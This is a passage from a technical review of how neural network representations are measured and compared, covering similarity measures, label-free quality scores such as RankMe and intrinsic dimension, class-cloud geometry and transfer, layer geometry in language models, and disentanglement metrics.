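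Comparisons between models and brains have a related problem. Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's or animal's brain activity predicts another's, and treat the result as the best score a model could reach. They usually attribute the unpredicted activity to noise. But if two brains encode a hard feature in incompatible ways, some of that activity encodes the feature, and a model could reach the supposed best score without computing it.

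### What the analysis can still establish

Using a different measure is unlikely to remove the bias. Lampinen and colleagues point out that many measures share it, including some that depend less obviously on variance. Giving every direction equal weight would also distort the score. In their small network, only two dimensions of the hidden layer could affect the output, so most of the score would come from directions that have no effect on it.

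Interventions can show whether a signal affects the output, but researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose which signals to change. They could confirm that the easy feature matters and never look for the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible, then checking whether the known signals account for all of it. In their example, changing the easy feature's signal would leave the answers about the hard feature unexplained, so the researcher would know to keep looking. This is much more difficult for a brain or a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of its behaviours.

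They still consider representational analysis useful. The strong signals it finds are often real causes of behaviour, and the networks trained on both features looked like the easy-only networks because they did share a computation. A high score can therefore be good evidence that two systems share something, but it is much weaker evidence that they share everything important.

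## Scoring the shape of a single embedding space

Similarity scores need a second representation to compare with, but someone choosing a pretrained network for a new task would rather grade each candidate separately. The standard way is to train a linear probe on the network's frozen features, which requires labels and a lot of computing time. For the largest network that Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) timed in *IdEst*, a probe on ImageNet took more than five hours, whereas a score computed from the shape of the embedding cloud took 13 minutes. Researchers call such scores label-free and use them in the hope that good representations have a recognisable shape.

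### What the scores measure

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) groups the scores by what they are computed from: the variance of the embeddings in different directions, the angles between embeddings, or the distances between close neighbours.

Scores based on variance are mainly a check for collapse, in which a network squeezes its inputs into a few directions. RankMe uses the singular values σᵢ of the representation matrix, which measure the cloud's spread along each principal component:

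RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σ_D)

The result is an effective rank, which is D if the cloud spreads equally in all D directions and 1 if it spreads in only one. Another score, α-ReQ, is the decay exponent α found by fitting a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), to the variances along the components, ordered from largest to smallest. An exponent of 0 means all the variances are equal. The researchers who proposed α-ReQ argued that the best representations have an exponent close to 1.

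Neither score distinguishes useful variation from noise. Layout A, which stores two independent signs as (a, b), has a RankMe of 2. Adding 98 units that contain only random noise, each as variable as a and b, would raise its RankMe to almost 100 if it were measured on enough inputs.

Self-Cluster uses angles. It scales every vector to length 1, so that the points lie on a sphere, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles between all N² pairs, including each point with itself. If S is that sum, then

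Self-Cluster = (S − E) / (N² − E), where E = N + N(N − 1)/D

E is the sum expected for random directions. The score is about 0 when the points are scattered evenly over the sphere and 1 when they all lie in the same direction. Arputharaj and colleagues found that a more elaborate score, diffusion spectral entropy, gives almost exactly the reverse ranking, with rank correlations of −0.998 or stronger between the two scores on every dataset.

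Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud of embeddings. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, has variance in three directions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point on it.

The usual estimate of intrinsic dimension needs only each point's two nearest neighbours. In an evenly dense d-dimensional cloud, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d. It follows that the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first with probability m^(−d). On a line, it is more than twice as far away half of the time. On a flat surface this happens a quarter of the time, and in ten dimensions about once in a thousand. If μᵢ is the ratio of the two distances for point i, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

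d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

This estimate assumes that points fall at random. Mordacq and colleagues instead placed points evenly along a helix, where each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. The ratios of those two distances approach 1, their logarithms approach 0, and the estimated dimension goes to infinity. Their own score, IdEst, uses the length of the points' minimum spanning tree, which grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d) for n points in d dimensions. The length stops growing on a line and grows as √n on a surface, so its growth rate gives the dimension. IdEst estimated the helix's dimension correctly.

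A theoretical bound gives some reason to prefer a low intrinsic dimension, d. For a classifier that fits its N training examples perfectly, the bound on test error shrinks as N^(−1/d). Halving the bound therefore takes 2^d times as many examples, or about a thousand times as many in 10 dimensions and a million in 20. But this is a bound on the rate, as Mordacq and colleagues acknowledge, and two representations of the same dimension can differ in actual error. A lower dimension also isn't always better, since a network that gave every photograph the same vector would have an intrinsic dimension of 0 and be useless.

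### The same cloud with the points swapped

Layout B, (a, ab), has the same four corners as layout A, with two of the inputs swapped. The table compares both with the shrunken copy of A, (a, b/10).

| Score | Layout A | Layout B | (a, b/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 2 | 2 | 1.36 |
| Decay exponent | 0 | 0 | 6.64 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.95 |
| Intrinsic dimension | No finite estimate | No finite estimate | 0.43 |

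Four points are far too few to estimate intrinsic dimension reliably. On a square, each corner also has two equally close neighbours, so the estimate fails for the same reason as it does on the evenly spaced helix. Replacing each corner with a small round cloud of many points would give an estimate of about 2 for both layouts.

The scores are identical for layouts A and B because they depend only on where the points are, not on which input each point belongs to. Yet a linear reader can recover b from A but not from B. Shrinking b to a tenth changes every score, although it doesn't change what a linear reader with unrestricted weights can recover.

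The same argument applies to a real network. Randomly shuffling an accurate network's vectors among 10,000 photographs would not change any label-free score, but a probe trained on half of the photographs would then do no better than chance on the rest. A label-free score can therefore predict accuracy only if training tends to produce useful assignments of vectors to inputs together with certain shapes, which has to be tested empirically.

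### Testing the scores on 260 models

Arputharaj and colleagues computed the scores from the final features of 260 vision models on six collections of images. Of these models, 209 had learned from labels, 32 by self-supervision, and 19 by both. Self-supervision uses unlabelled images, for example by training a network to give two crops of a photograph similar vectors. The researchers measured accuracy with a linear classifier fitted by regularised least squares, then repeated the analysis with a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest training image. Because many of the models were closely related, they resampled whole groups of related models in their significance tests.

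The table shows rank correlations with the linear classifier's accuracy and marks those that were not statistically significant as "n.s." The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | Self-Cluster | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | 0.09 (n.s.) | −0.26 | 0.15 (n.s.) |
| ImageNet | −0.63 | 0.22 | −0.09 (n.s.) | 0.16 (n.s.) |
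| CIFAR-100 | −0.60 | 0.24 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 0.33 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.55 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | −0.27 | 0.37 |

Intrinsic dimension was the only score that correlated significantly with accuracy on all six datasets, and models with lower dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong for recognising objects and flowers but weak for scenes and satellite images, where RankMe did better. Switching to the nearest-neighbour classifier hardly changed the results for intrinsic dimension. Larger models tend to be more accurate, but after correcting for the number of parameters, the correlation with intrinsic dimension remained significant on every dataset except Places-365. The ImageNet result may be less reliable because most of the models were trained on ImageNet.

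Much of the condition number's success as a predictor of accuracy on EuroSAT depended on the choice of classifier. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, its correlation with accuracy fell to 0.33 on EuroSAT and to between −0.03 and 0.19 on the other five datasets. Arputharaj and colleagues concluded that its apparent predictive power was an artefact of the least-squares solver, whose answers depend directly on the condition number, and dropped the measure from the rest of the analysis. Their explanation leaves unclear why a high condition number, which should make a least-squares fit worse, went with higher accuracy here.

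The decay exponent failed for a different reason. Estimating it requires choosing which part of the spectrum to fit, and on Flowers-102 this choice could change the correlation with accuracy from 0.31 to −0.29, both statistically significant.

### Architecture and training change the results

RankMe correlated much more strongly with accuracy when Arputharaj and colleagues analysed four families of architecture separately. The correlation was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset, and reached 0.94 for one family on Places-365. Intrinsic dimension correlated significantly with accuracy in only 16 combinations. Its correlation on CIFAR-100 was −0.06 among ResNets, compared with −0.60 for all the models together.

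RankMe's success within families may depend more on the networks' width than on how they use it. A layer's RankMe cannot exceed its number of units, and wider models in a family are often larger and more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by width, only one of the 24 correlations was still significantly positive, and several became strongly negative. *What Makes a Good Layer?* (2026) found the same problem in music models, where effective rank had a correlation of 0.82 with layer width but only 0.02 with the quality of each model's best layer.

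The training objective mattered most for Self-Cluster. Among self-supervised models, a more even spread over the sphere went with higher accuracy on five of the six datasets, with correlations between −0.63 and −0.91. Among models trained on labels, none of the correlations was significant. Many self-supervised objectives explicitly push vectors apart to prevent collapse, which training on labels does not do, so for self-supervised models the score partly measures how well the training worked.

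A Self-Cluster score near 1 doesn't always mean total collapse. If every point in layout A moves ten units to the right, the score rises from −0.33 to 0.95 because all four vectors now point in nearly the same direction, yet a linear readout with an adjustable constant still works exactly as well. Vision transformers trained on labels often scored near 1. A large component common to all inputs could explain this, though Arputharaj and colleagues did not test it.

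Mordacq and colleagues also found that models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate. Across 33 models trained without conventional labels, IdEst had a rank correlation of −0.74 with ImageNet accuracy, compared with 0.49 for RankMe. Models trained to match images with text fitted the trend worst. While one self-supervised network was learning, its effective rank rose as its intrinsic dimension fell. This is possible because a cloud of points, like the helix, can coil through more directions while keeping few degrees of freedom.

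In a more practical test, they trained networks with three self-supervised methods under many settings, then used each score to choose one network per method. The table shows the chosen networks' accuracy on ImageNet.

| Choice | VICReg | DINO | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best available | 37.5% and 69.1% | 48.4% and 69.1% | 49.0% and 66.5% |
| Decay exponent | 53.5% | 58.6% | 49.0% |
| RankMe | 69.1% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
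| IdEst | 65.5% | 65.5% | 66.4% |

RankMe selected the best VICReg network, but VICReg's training objective directly rewards a high effective rank. For all three methods, the network IdEst selected was within four percentage points of the best one available. IdEst is therefore useful for avoiding bad settings without labels, though someone with labels could have gained several points by training probes.

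### Classes as clouds

Labels let us examine the shape of each class separately. The embeddings of dog photographs form one cloud, and those of truck photographs form another. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) use a method called GLUE to measure how easily a flat surface can separate such clouds.

GLUE projects the space onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and checks whether the clouds are still linearly separable. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable at least half the time. Well-separated clouds remain separable even when projected onto few dimensions, so they have a low critical dimension.

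Unlike the label-free scores, this measure distinguishes layouts A and B. Suppose the two classes are b = +1 and b = −1. In layout A, they are the top and bottom edges of the square. Projecting the square onto a random line keeps them apart when the line is closer to vertical than to horizontal, which happens exactly half the time, so the critical dimension is 1. In layout B, the classes are the square's diagonals, which no line can separate even before projection, so no number of dimensions is enough. With classes based on ab, the results would be reversed.

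GLUE relates the critical dimension to three properties of the clouds:

N_crit = P × D_eff / (Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²))

P is the number of classes. The effective dimension, D_eff, reflects how many directions a typical cloud spreads over, and the effective radius, R_eff, is the cloud's size relative to its centre's distance from the origin. Both give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes, much as a support vector machine relies on the examples nearest to the boundary. Effective utility, Ψ_eff, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its clouds without making them correspondingly easier to separate.

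For two classes with an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, the critical dimension is 20 / (0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving the effective dimension reduces it to about 6, and halving the radius instead reduces it to about 4. A network can therefore make its training classes easier to separate by reducing the effective dimension or the radius of their clouds.

Networks differ in how far they do this. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2024) compared ten networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture. In later layers, the networks trained on labels had smaller, lower-dimensional class clouds than the self-supervised ones, which made their classes easier to separate. The self-supervised networks' clouds were oriented more alike. That difference disappeared when the researchers replaced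 the classes with random groups of images, so a measure that ignored class membership would not have detected it.

### Good classifiers that transfer badly

Compact clouds help with the classes a network has learned but may hurt with new ones. Chou and colleagues trained ResNets, VGGs and several other convolutional architectures on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For each architecture, they varied the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random start. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with CIFAR-10's.

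Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy could differ markedly on the new classes. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted these differences only weakly and inconsistently, as did simple statistics such as the share of active units. The effective dimension and utility of the CIFAR-10 clouds predicted them much better, and networks with higher values transferred better. This held across architectures, sizes and optimisers, and when the new classes came from downsized ImageNet photographs. Participation ratio, a simpler count of the directions in which a class varies, also predicted transfer well.

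Chou and colleagues suggest that networks with very compressed clouds have overspecialised. A network that only has to recognise trucks can discard most of what distinguishes one truck from another, but a later task may require telling a pickup truck from a tank. The idea is plausible, but they say it still needs a firmer theoretical basis. Higher dimensionality predicts better transfer only among trained networks of comparable accuracy, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional class clouds and transfer poorly.

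It also applies only to new classes. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with noise, fog, pixelation and similar corruptions, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though an imperfect one. The relationship between geometry and accuracy varied with the type of corruption. Extra variation within each class has no obvious benefit when the task is to recognize the same ten classes in worse conditions.

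### Choosing between two sets of weights

Chou and colleagues then tried the rule on 20 architectures from PyTorch's public collection. Each comes with two sets of trained weights, and the second, v2, always has higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that one version would transfer better if its effective dimension and its utility on ImageNet classes were both higher by more than the measurement error, and otherwise made no prediction. They tested the predictions by training linear probes on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

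Their published results list 14 architectures with a prediction, which makes 126 comparisons. The geometric rule chose the better version in 92 of them, or 73%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37.22% for choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy. But 37.22% is 67 out of 180, so it appears to cover all 20 architectures, including those for which the geometric rule made no prediction. The fair comparison uses the same 126 cases:

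| Rule | Correct out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher effective dimension and utility | 92 | 73.0% |
| Always choose v1 | 85 | 67.5% |
| Higher ImageNet accuracy (always v2) | 40 | 31.7% |

One comparison was a tie, so the totals for the last two rules add up to 125. On the same cases, ImageNet accuracy was an even worse guide than the reported figure suggests. But the geometric rule was right in only seven more comparisons than always choosing the older (v1) weights. It favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, so the two rules differed only on Wide ResNet, where the geometric rule correctly favoured v2 on eight of nine datasets. Its advantage therefore comes from a single architecture. The nine results for each architecture also aren't independent, because they come from the same two sets of weights.

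The geometric rule's worst failures were on large vision transformers. For ViT-H/14, the largest, the rule favoured v1, which did better on only one of nine datasets. On iNaturalist, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, v2 was ten percentage points more accurate. For ViT-L/16, the rule was right on four datasets, although v1 and v2 differed more in effective dimension than in any of the other 13 pairs. For the smaller ViT-B/16, it was right on seven. Without these three transformers, the rule was right in 80 of 99 comparisons.

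These transformer pairs were trained differently from the others. For v1, only a final linear layer was fitted to ImageNet, on top of features from earlier training, while for v2 the whole network was adjusted. The failures could therefore reflect the training method, the architecture or the size of the models, and three pairs are too few to tell which.

Other measures of the class clouds, alone or in pairs, were right between 62% and 76% of the time, so effective dimension and utility are not clearly the best predictors. The advantage also appears mostly with frozen features. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on flowers and cars, the two versions performed about equally well in the end, although v1 sometimes learned faster.

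### When low dimension is good and when high dimension is

Quality was associated with low dimension in the study of 260 models and with high dimension in the work on class clouds. These findings need not conflict, because they concern different quantities. Arputharaj and colleagues measured the local dimension of a cloud containing every class. Chou and colleagues measured how widely individual classes spread, at a larger scale and with most weight on the points near a boundary. A network could score well by both standards if each class formed a long, coiled thread, which would have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spread over many directions.

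The two studies also compared different groups of models. Arputharaj and colleagues pooled architectures of very different ages, sizes and quality, while Chou and colleagues compared networks of one architecture that were already good at the original task. A trend across the whole pool may not hold within such a narrow group, just as the trend for intrinsic dimension on CIFAR-100 almost disappeared among ResNets.

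The studies also measured dimension on different images. Arputharaj and colleagues used the same dataset for dimension and accuracy, whereas Chou and colleagues measured dimension on the original classes and tested accuracy on new ones. For Flowers-102, then, Arputharaj and colleagues measured the dimension of a cloud of flower images. A network might compress its original classes too much and still arrange unfamiliar flowers in an untidy cloud with a high intrinsic dimension. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mordacq and colleagues found that low intrinsic dimension on ImageNet also predicted accuracy on other datasets. The kind of dimension and the choice of models therefore probably matter more, and computing both measures for the same networks would test that.

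Low intrinsic dimension on the target images is some evidence in favour of a model when choosing from a varied collection for object recognition. If the choice is between two versions of the same convolutional network and the classes will be new, there is some evidence for preferring the version whose embeddings spread more widely within each class.

### The layers of language models

Most of this evidence comes from the final features of vision models. In language models, researchers have mainly used similar scores to compare the layers of one network. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the final one, by an average of 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often about halfway through. They suggest that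 the last layers specialise too much in the training objective, which for most of these models is predicting the next word.

Scores of shape also change in the middle layers, but not all in the same direction. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the vectors within a text spread, using an entropy similar to the one in RankMe. In models that predict the next word, this spread dipped sharply in the middle layers. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found that intrinsic dimension peaks there, but it compared only the last vector of each text, across thousands of texts. The two results are compatible because a model can make the vectors within each text more alike while making the texts differ from one another in more ways.

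Even at its peak, intrinsic dimension is a small fraction of the layer width. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), it was about 19 to 22 in all six models, or 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. It hardly varied with width, unlike the effective rank of the music models.

Several results link the peak in intrinsic dimension to useful representations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes findings that layers with higher intrinsic dimension correspond better to human brain activity. In the music models that generate a sequence step by step, intrinsic dimension peaked at the depths where *What Makes a Good Layer?* found the best performance on tasks about meaning and rhythm. The pattern is reversed in the final features of vision models, where lower dimension goes with higher quality.

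The direction may reverse again in a language model's last layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found that better-performing Llama models had lower intrinsic dimension there, though it calls the measure only a weak proxy for how well a model generalises. This fits the idea that a model gathers many features of the context in its middle layers and then discards those irrelevant to the answer.

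The middle layers don't always have high intrinsic dimension, however. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) recorded models as they worked through problems that shared underlying rules but used different vocabularies. Intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers, at about the depth where probes became better at identifying the rule and the representations of the two vocabularies became more similar. Problems built on a few abstract rules may need fewer dimensions than general text, so a low value could mean that the model had discarded the wording. The best layers can therefore be where intrinsic dimension peaks or where it dips, depending on the input text.

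Correlations across layers are also easy to overrate. Each layer makes a limited change to the previous layer's output, so scores and task performance both tend to vary smoothly with depth. Two quantities that rise and then fall over 32 layers can correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

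## Checking a measure when the right answer is unknown

Researchers have no known correct answer for how good a representation is or how similar two representations are, so they check their measures against things they can observe: what the networks do, how the networks were built, the recorded factors used to generate synthetic data, or people's judgements of whether a feature makes sense. Each check relies on an assumption about how the observation relates to the representation, and sometimes that assumption determines the result in advance.

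### Behaviour as the standard

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two requirements from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, so that it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, so that it doesn't respond to other changes. They mainly compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a version of CCA that gives more weight to directions accounting for more of the representation.

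A test of specificity compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. PWCCA did badly, rating layer 7 of one model as further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish the other model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the same network, and Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were four or five steps apart.

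To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two models with different random starts. They also tracked how well a linear probe could tell positive from negative film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table covers BERT's last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion.

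| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Ding and colleagues concluded that CKA misses changes outside the ten largest principal components. It misses them because it squares the components' variances, which also lets easy features hide hard ones.

The detection threshold relies on the assumption that models with different random seeds are essentially the same. The same researchers later found that this isn't quite true. They examined 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds. The copies performed alike on ordinary sentence pairs, but on pairs designed to expose a reliance on shared words, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. If a measure shows a difference between models with different seeds, it may therefore be right.

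They then replaced these intuitions with a general procedure. The representation with the highest accuracy f in a set serves as the reference A. For every other representation B, the procedure calculates the distance d(A, B) and the accuracy difference |f(A) − f(B)|. The measure's score is the rank correlation between these distances and accuracy differences.

| What varies | Accuracy used | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
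|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe on question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
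| Training seed of an image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not available |

Procrustes distance always performed close to the best measure, which is why Ding and colleagues favoured it. No measure did well in the last three rows.

If measures of arrangement are judged only by how well they track differences in behaviour, there's no need for them, because the difference in accuracy correlates perfectly with itself and would get the top score on every test. Ding and colleagues considered defining similarity by this difference but objected that a handful of probes may miss real differences. That is a good reason to want a measure of the representation itself. However, a high correlation with the probes can't show that the measure detects the differences they miss.

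The standard can also penalise a correct answer. Suppose f is a linear reader's average accuracy on b and ab. Layout A, which stores (a, b), gives 100% on b and at best 75% on ab, while layout B, which stores (a, ab), gives the reverse. Both average 87.5%, so the correct distance under this standard is zero, even though the layouts differ. The identity and stretched networks also have the same outputs but different similarity matrices, and a measure of arrangement should reflect that difference.

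The result on misleading sentence pairs is the least circular because Ding and colleagues calculated the distances from ordinary sentences only. The distances therefore predicted differences in behaviour on inputs not used to calculate them. The correlations were moderate, though, and the similar tests in the last three rows mostly failed.

### Networks built to differ

In *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) added a standard based on how networks are constructed. They trained groups of networks in deliberately different ways, then checked whether a measure rated networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The benchmark covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests use the networks' behaviour, and the other four use their construction.

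| Test | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Give lower similarity to networks whose accuracies differ more |
| Output difference | Give lower similarity to networks that disagree more on individual inputs |
| Random labels | Separate networks trained on different shares of random labels |
| Shortcuts | Separate networks by how reliably an added cue gave away the label in training |
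| Augmentation | Separate networks trained with different amounts of altered data |
| Layer order | Give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in one network |

No measure ranked first in every domain. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a version of neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the total number of distinct neighbours, did best for vision, although researchers rarely use it there. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

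The next table shows results for one language model, BERT trained on film reviews, and one vision model, ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. For random labels and shortcuts, the score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every other pair. For layer order, the score is a rank correlation.

| Measure | Random labels, BERT | Random labels, ResNet | Shortcuts, BERT | Shortcuts, ResNet | Layer order, BERT | Layer order, ResNet |
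|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

Low scores on the first two tests are hard to compare because the chance level depends on the number of groups. With two groups of five networks, 20 of the 45 pairs are same-group pairs, so a random ranking scores about 0.44. With five groups of five, it scores about 0.17. Even so, half of the 24 measures separated the shortcut groups perfectly in ResNet, the vision model, while none scored above 0.64 in BERT, the language model.

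Either the measures missed a real difference in BERT, or the training had not produced one. Training networks to differ doesn't settle which, because researchers control the training but not what a network learns from it. Klabunde and colleagues checked the networks' validation performance to confirm that each group behaved as intended, and adjusted the training if it didn't. This is sensible, but it makes behaviour the standard again, and they acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour could still work differently inside.

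The layer-order test has a similar weakness. Multiplying the second coordinate by a turns layout A into layout B, and doing it again restores layout A. In a network with those two steps, the first and third layers would be identical and the second would differ from both, so an accurate measure would fail the test. Real networks probably don't reverse earlier steps very often, so the test's assumption is reasonable on average, but it is still an assumption about the representations being measured.

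### Recovering model families and brain regions

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used networks that already existed. They took 35 vision models, all trained on ImageNet, and sorted them into families by architecture and by whether they had learned from labels. They then calculated how well each measure separated the families:

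d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / √((σ²_within + σ²_between)/2)

Here σ² is the variance of the similarity scores in each group.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching of units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Measures that fit one representation to the other separated the families less well the more flexible the maps they allowed. RSA and CKA are nearly the same measure when the data are centred appropriately, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

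Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain scans of four people looking at the same 1,000 photographs. The measures that did best gave high similarity scores to the same visual region in different people and lower scores to different regions. Brain regions are a better standard than model families because anatomy gives independent grounds for thinking that the regions differ.

A low d′ doesn't make linear regression a bad measure. The network families may contain much the same linearly readable information but arrange it differently, in which case regression would be right to rate them as similar. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the result reflects shared information or a limitation of the measures. A researcher can therefore use the ranking to choose a measure for identifying a network's family, but not to decide which measure is correct.

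They also combined the measures using similarity network fusion. This method turns each measure's scores into a network of links between models, then repeatedly updates each network using the others, so that links supported by several measures grow stronger. This raised d′ to 12.42 for the models. Some of the increase may come from smoothing during the updates, which would tighten any clusters and so reduce the variance in the d′ formula. Averaging the measures did not produce a similar increase, but a better control would apply the same smoothing to one measure alone.

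When Wu and colleagues grouped the models by their fused scores, self-supervised models unexpectedly clustered together regardless of architecture, and two hybrid architectures joined models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They treat this as a discovery about the models. But they had judged the method by how well it recovered families defined in advance, and by that standard a cluster that crosses family lines is an error. Without other evidence, it's hard to say whether such a cluster reflects a flaw in the measure or in the predefined families.

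### Data with recorded causes

Synthetic data avoid some of this uncertainty because a program generates each input from recorded factors. In the standard dSprites dataset, each image shows one simple shape, and the factors are its type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. A disentanglement score measures how well a representation separates such factors.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, calculate the mutual information between the factor and every unit. Subtract the second-highest value from the highest, divide by the factor's entropy, and average over the K factors:

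MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best unit; vₖ) − I(second-best unit; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

The score is 1 if, for every factor, one unit determines it completely and no other unit holds any information about it. Chen and colleagues subtracted the second-best unit's information so that the score would fall if rotating a neat representation made several units share each factor, or if a second unit repeated the first.

The table shows the MIG of five representations of the signs a and b. The rotated copy is layout A turned by 45 degrees, so its units are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2.

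| Representation | Gap for a | Gap for b | MIG | What a linear reader can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both |
| (a, ab) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Only a |
| (a, b, b) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Both |
| Rotated copy of (a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| (2a + b, random noise) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Only a |

In the rotated copy, each unit holds half a bit about a and half a bit about b, so both gaps are 0, but a linear reader can undo the rotation. In the last row, the first unit takes the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, which identify the signs of both a and b. The MIG is perfect even though this one unit encodes both, a weakness that *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of these scores, also points out. A linear reader can't recover b from that unit because b alternates between +1 and −1 as the unit's value falls from 3 to −3.

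In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) separate some of the properties that MIG combines. They train probes to predict the factors and record how important each unit is to each prediction. Disentanglement is high if each unit matters for predicting only one factor, and completeness is high if predicting each factor depends on only one unit. Informativeness is how well the best probe predicts the factors. Explicitness is high if even a weak probe does nearly as well as the best one. The rotated copy has the worst possible disentanglement and completeness but perfect informativeness and explicitness for a linear probe.

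On photographs of an object with seven recorded factors, an autoencoder with ten units scored 0.99 for informativeness and 0.72 for explicitness, while one with 500 units scored 1.0 and 0.93. The smaller network held nearly all the information about the factors, but in a form that was harder for a weak probe to read.

The recorded factors are known causes of the images, but the way a program divides them up is partly arbitrary. A programmer could specify a shape's position by its distance and direction from the centre instead of by horizontal and vertical coordinates, and generate the same images. If the programmer used horizontal and vertical coordinates, a network that represented distance and direction would score badly only because of that choice. Researchers also choose which factors to count. Chen and colleagues treated the type of shape in dSprites as noise when they calculated MIG,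 so representing it well did not raise a network's score.

### Why data alone cannot reveal the causes

Researchers know the factors that generated the data only when the data is synthetic, so they hoped that networks could find these factors from unlabelled examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

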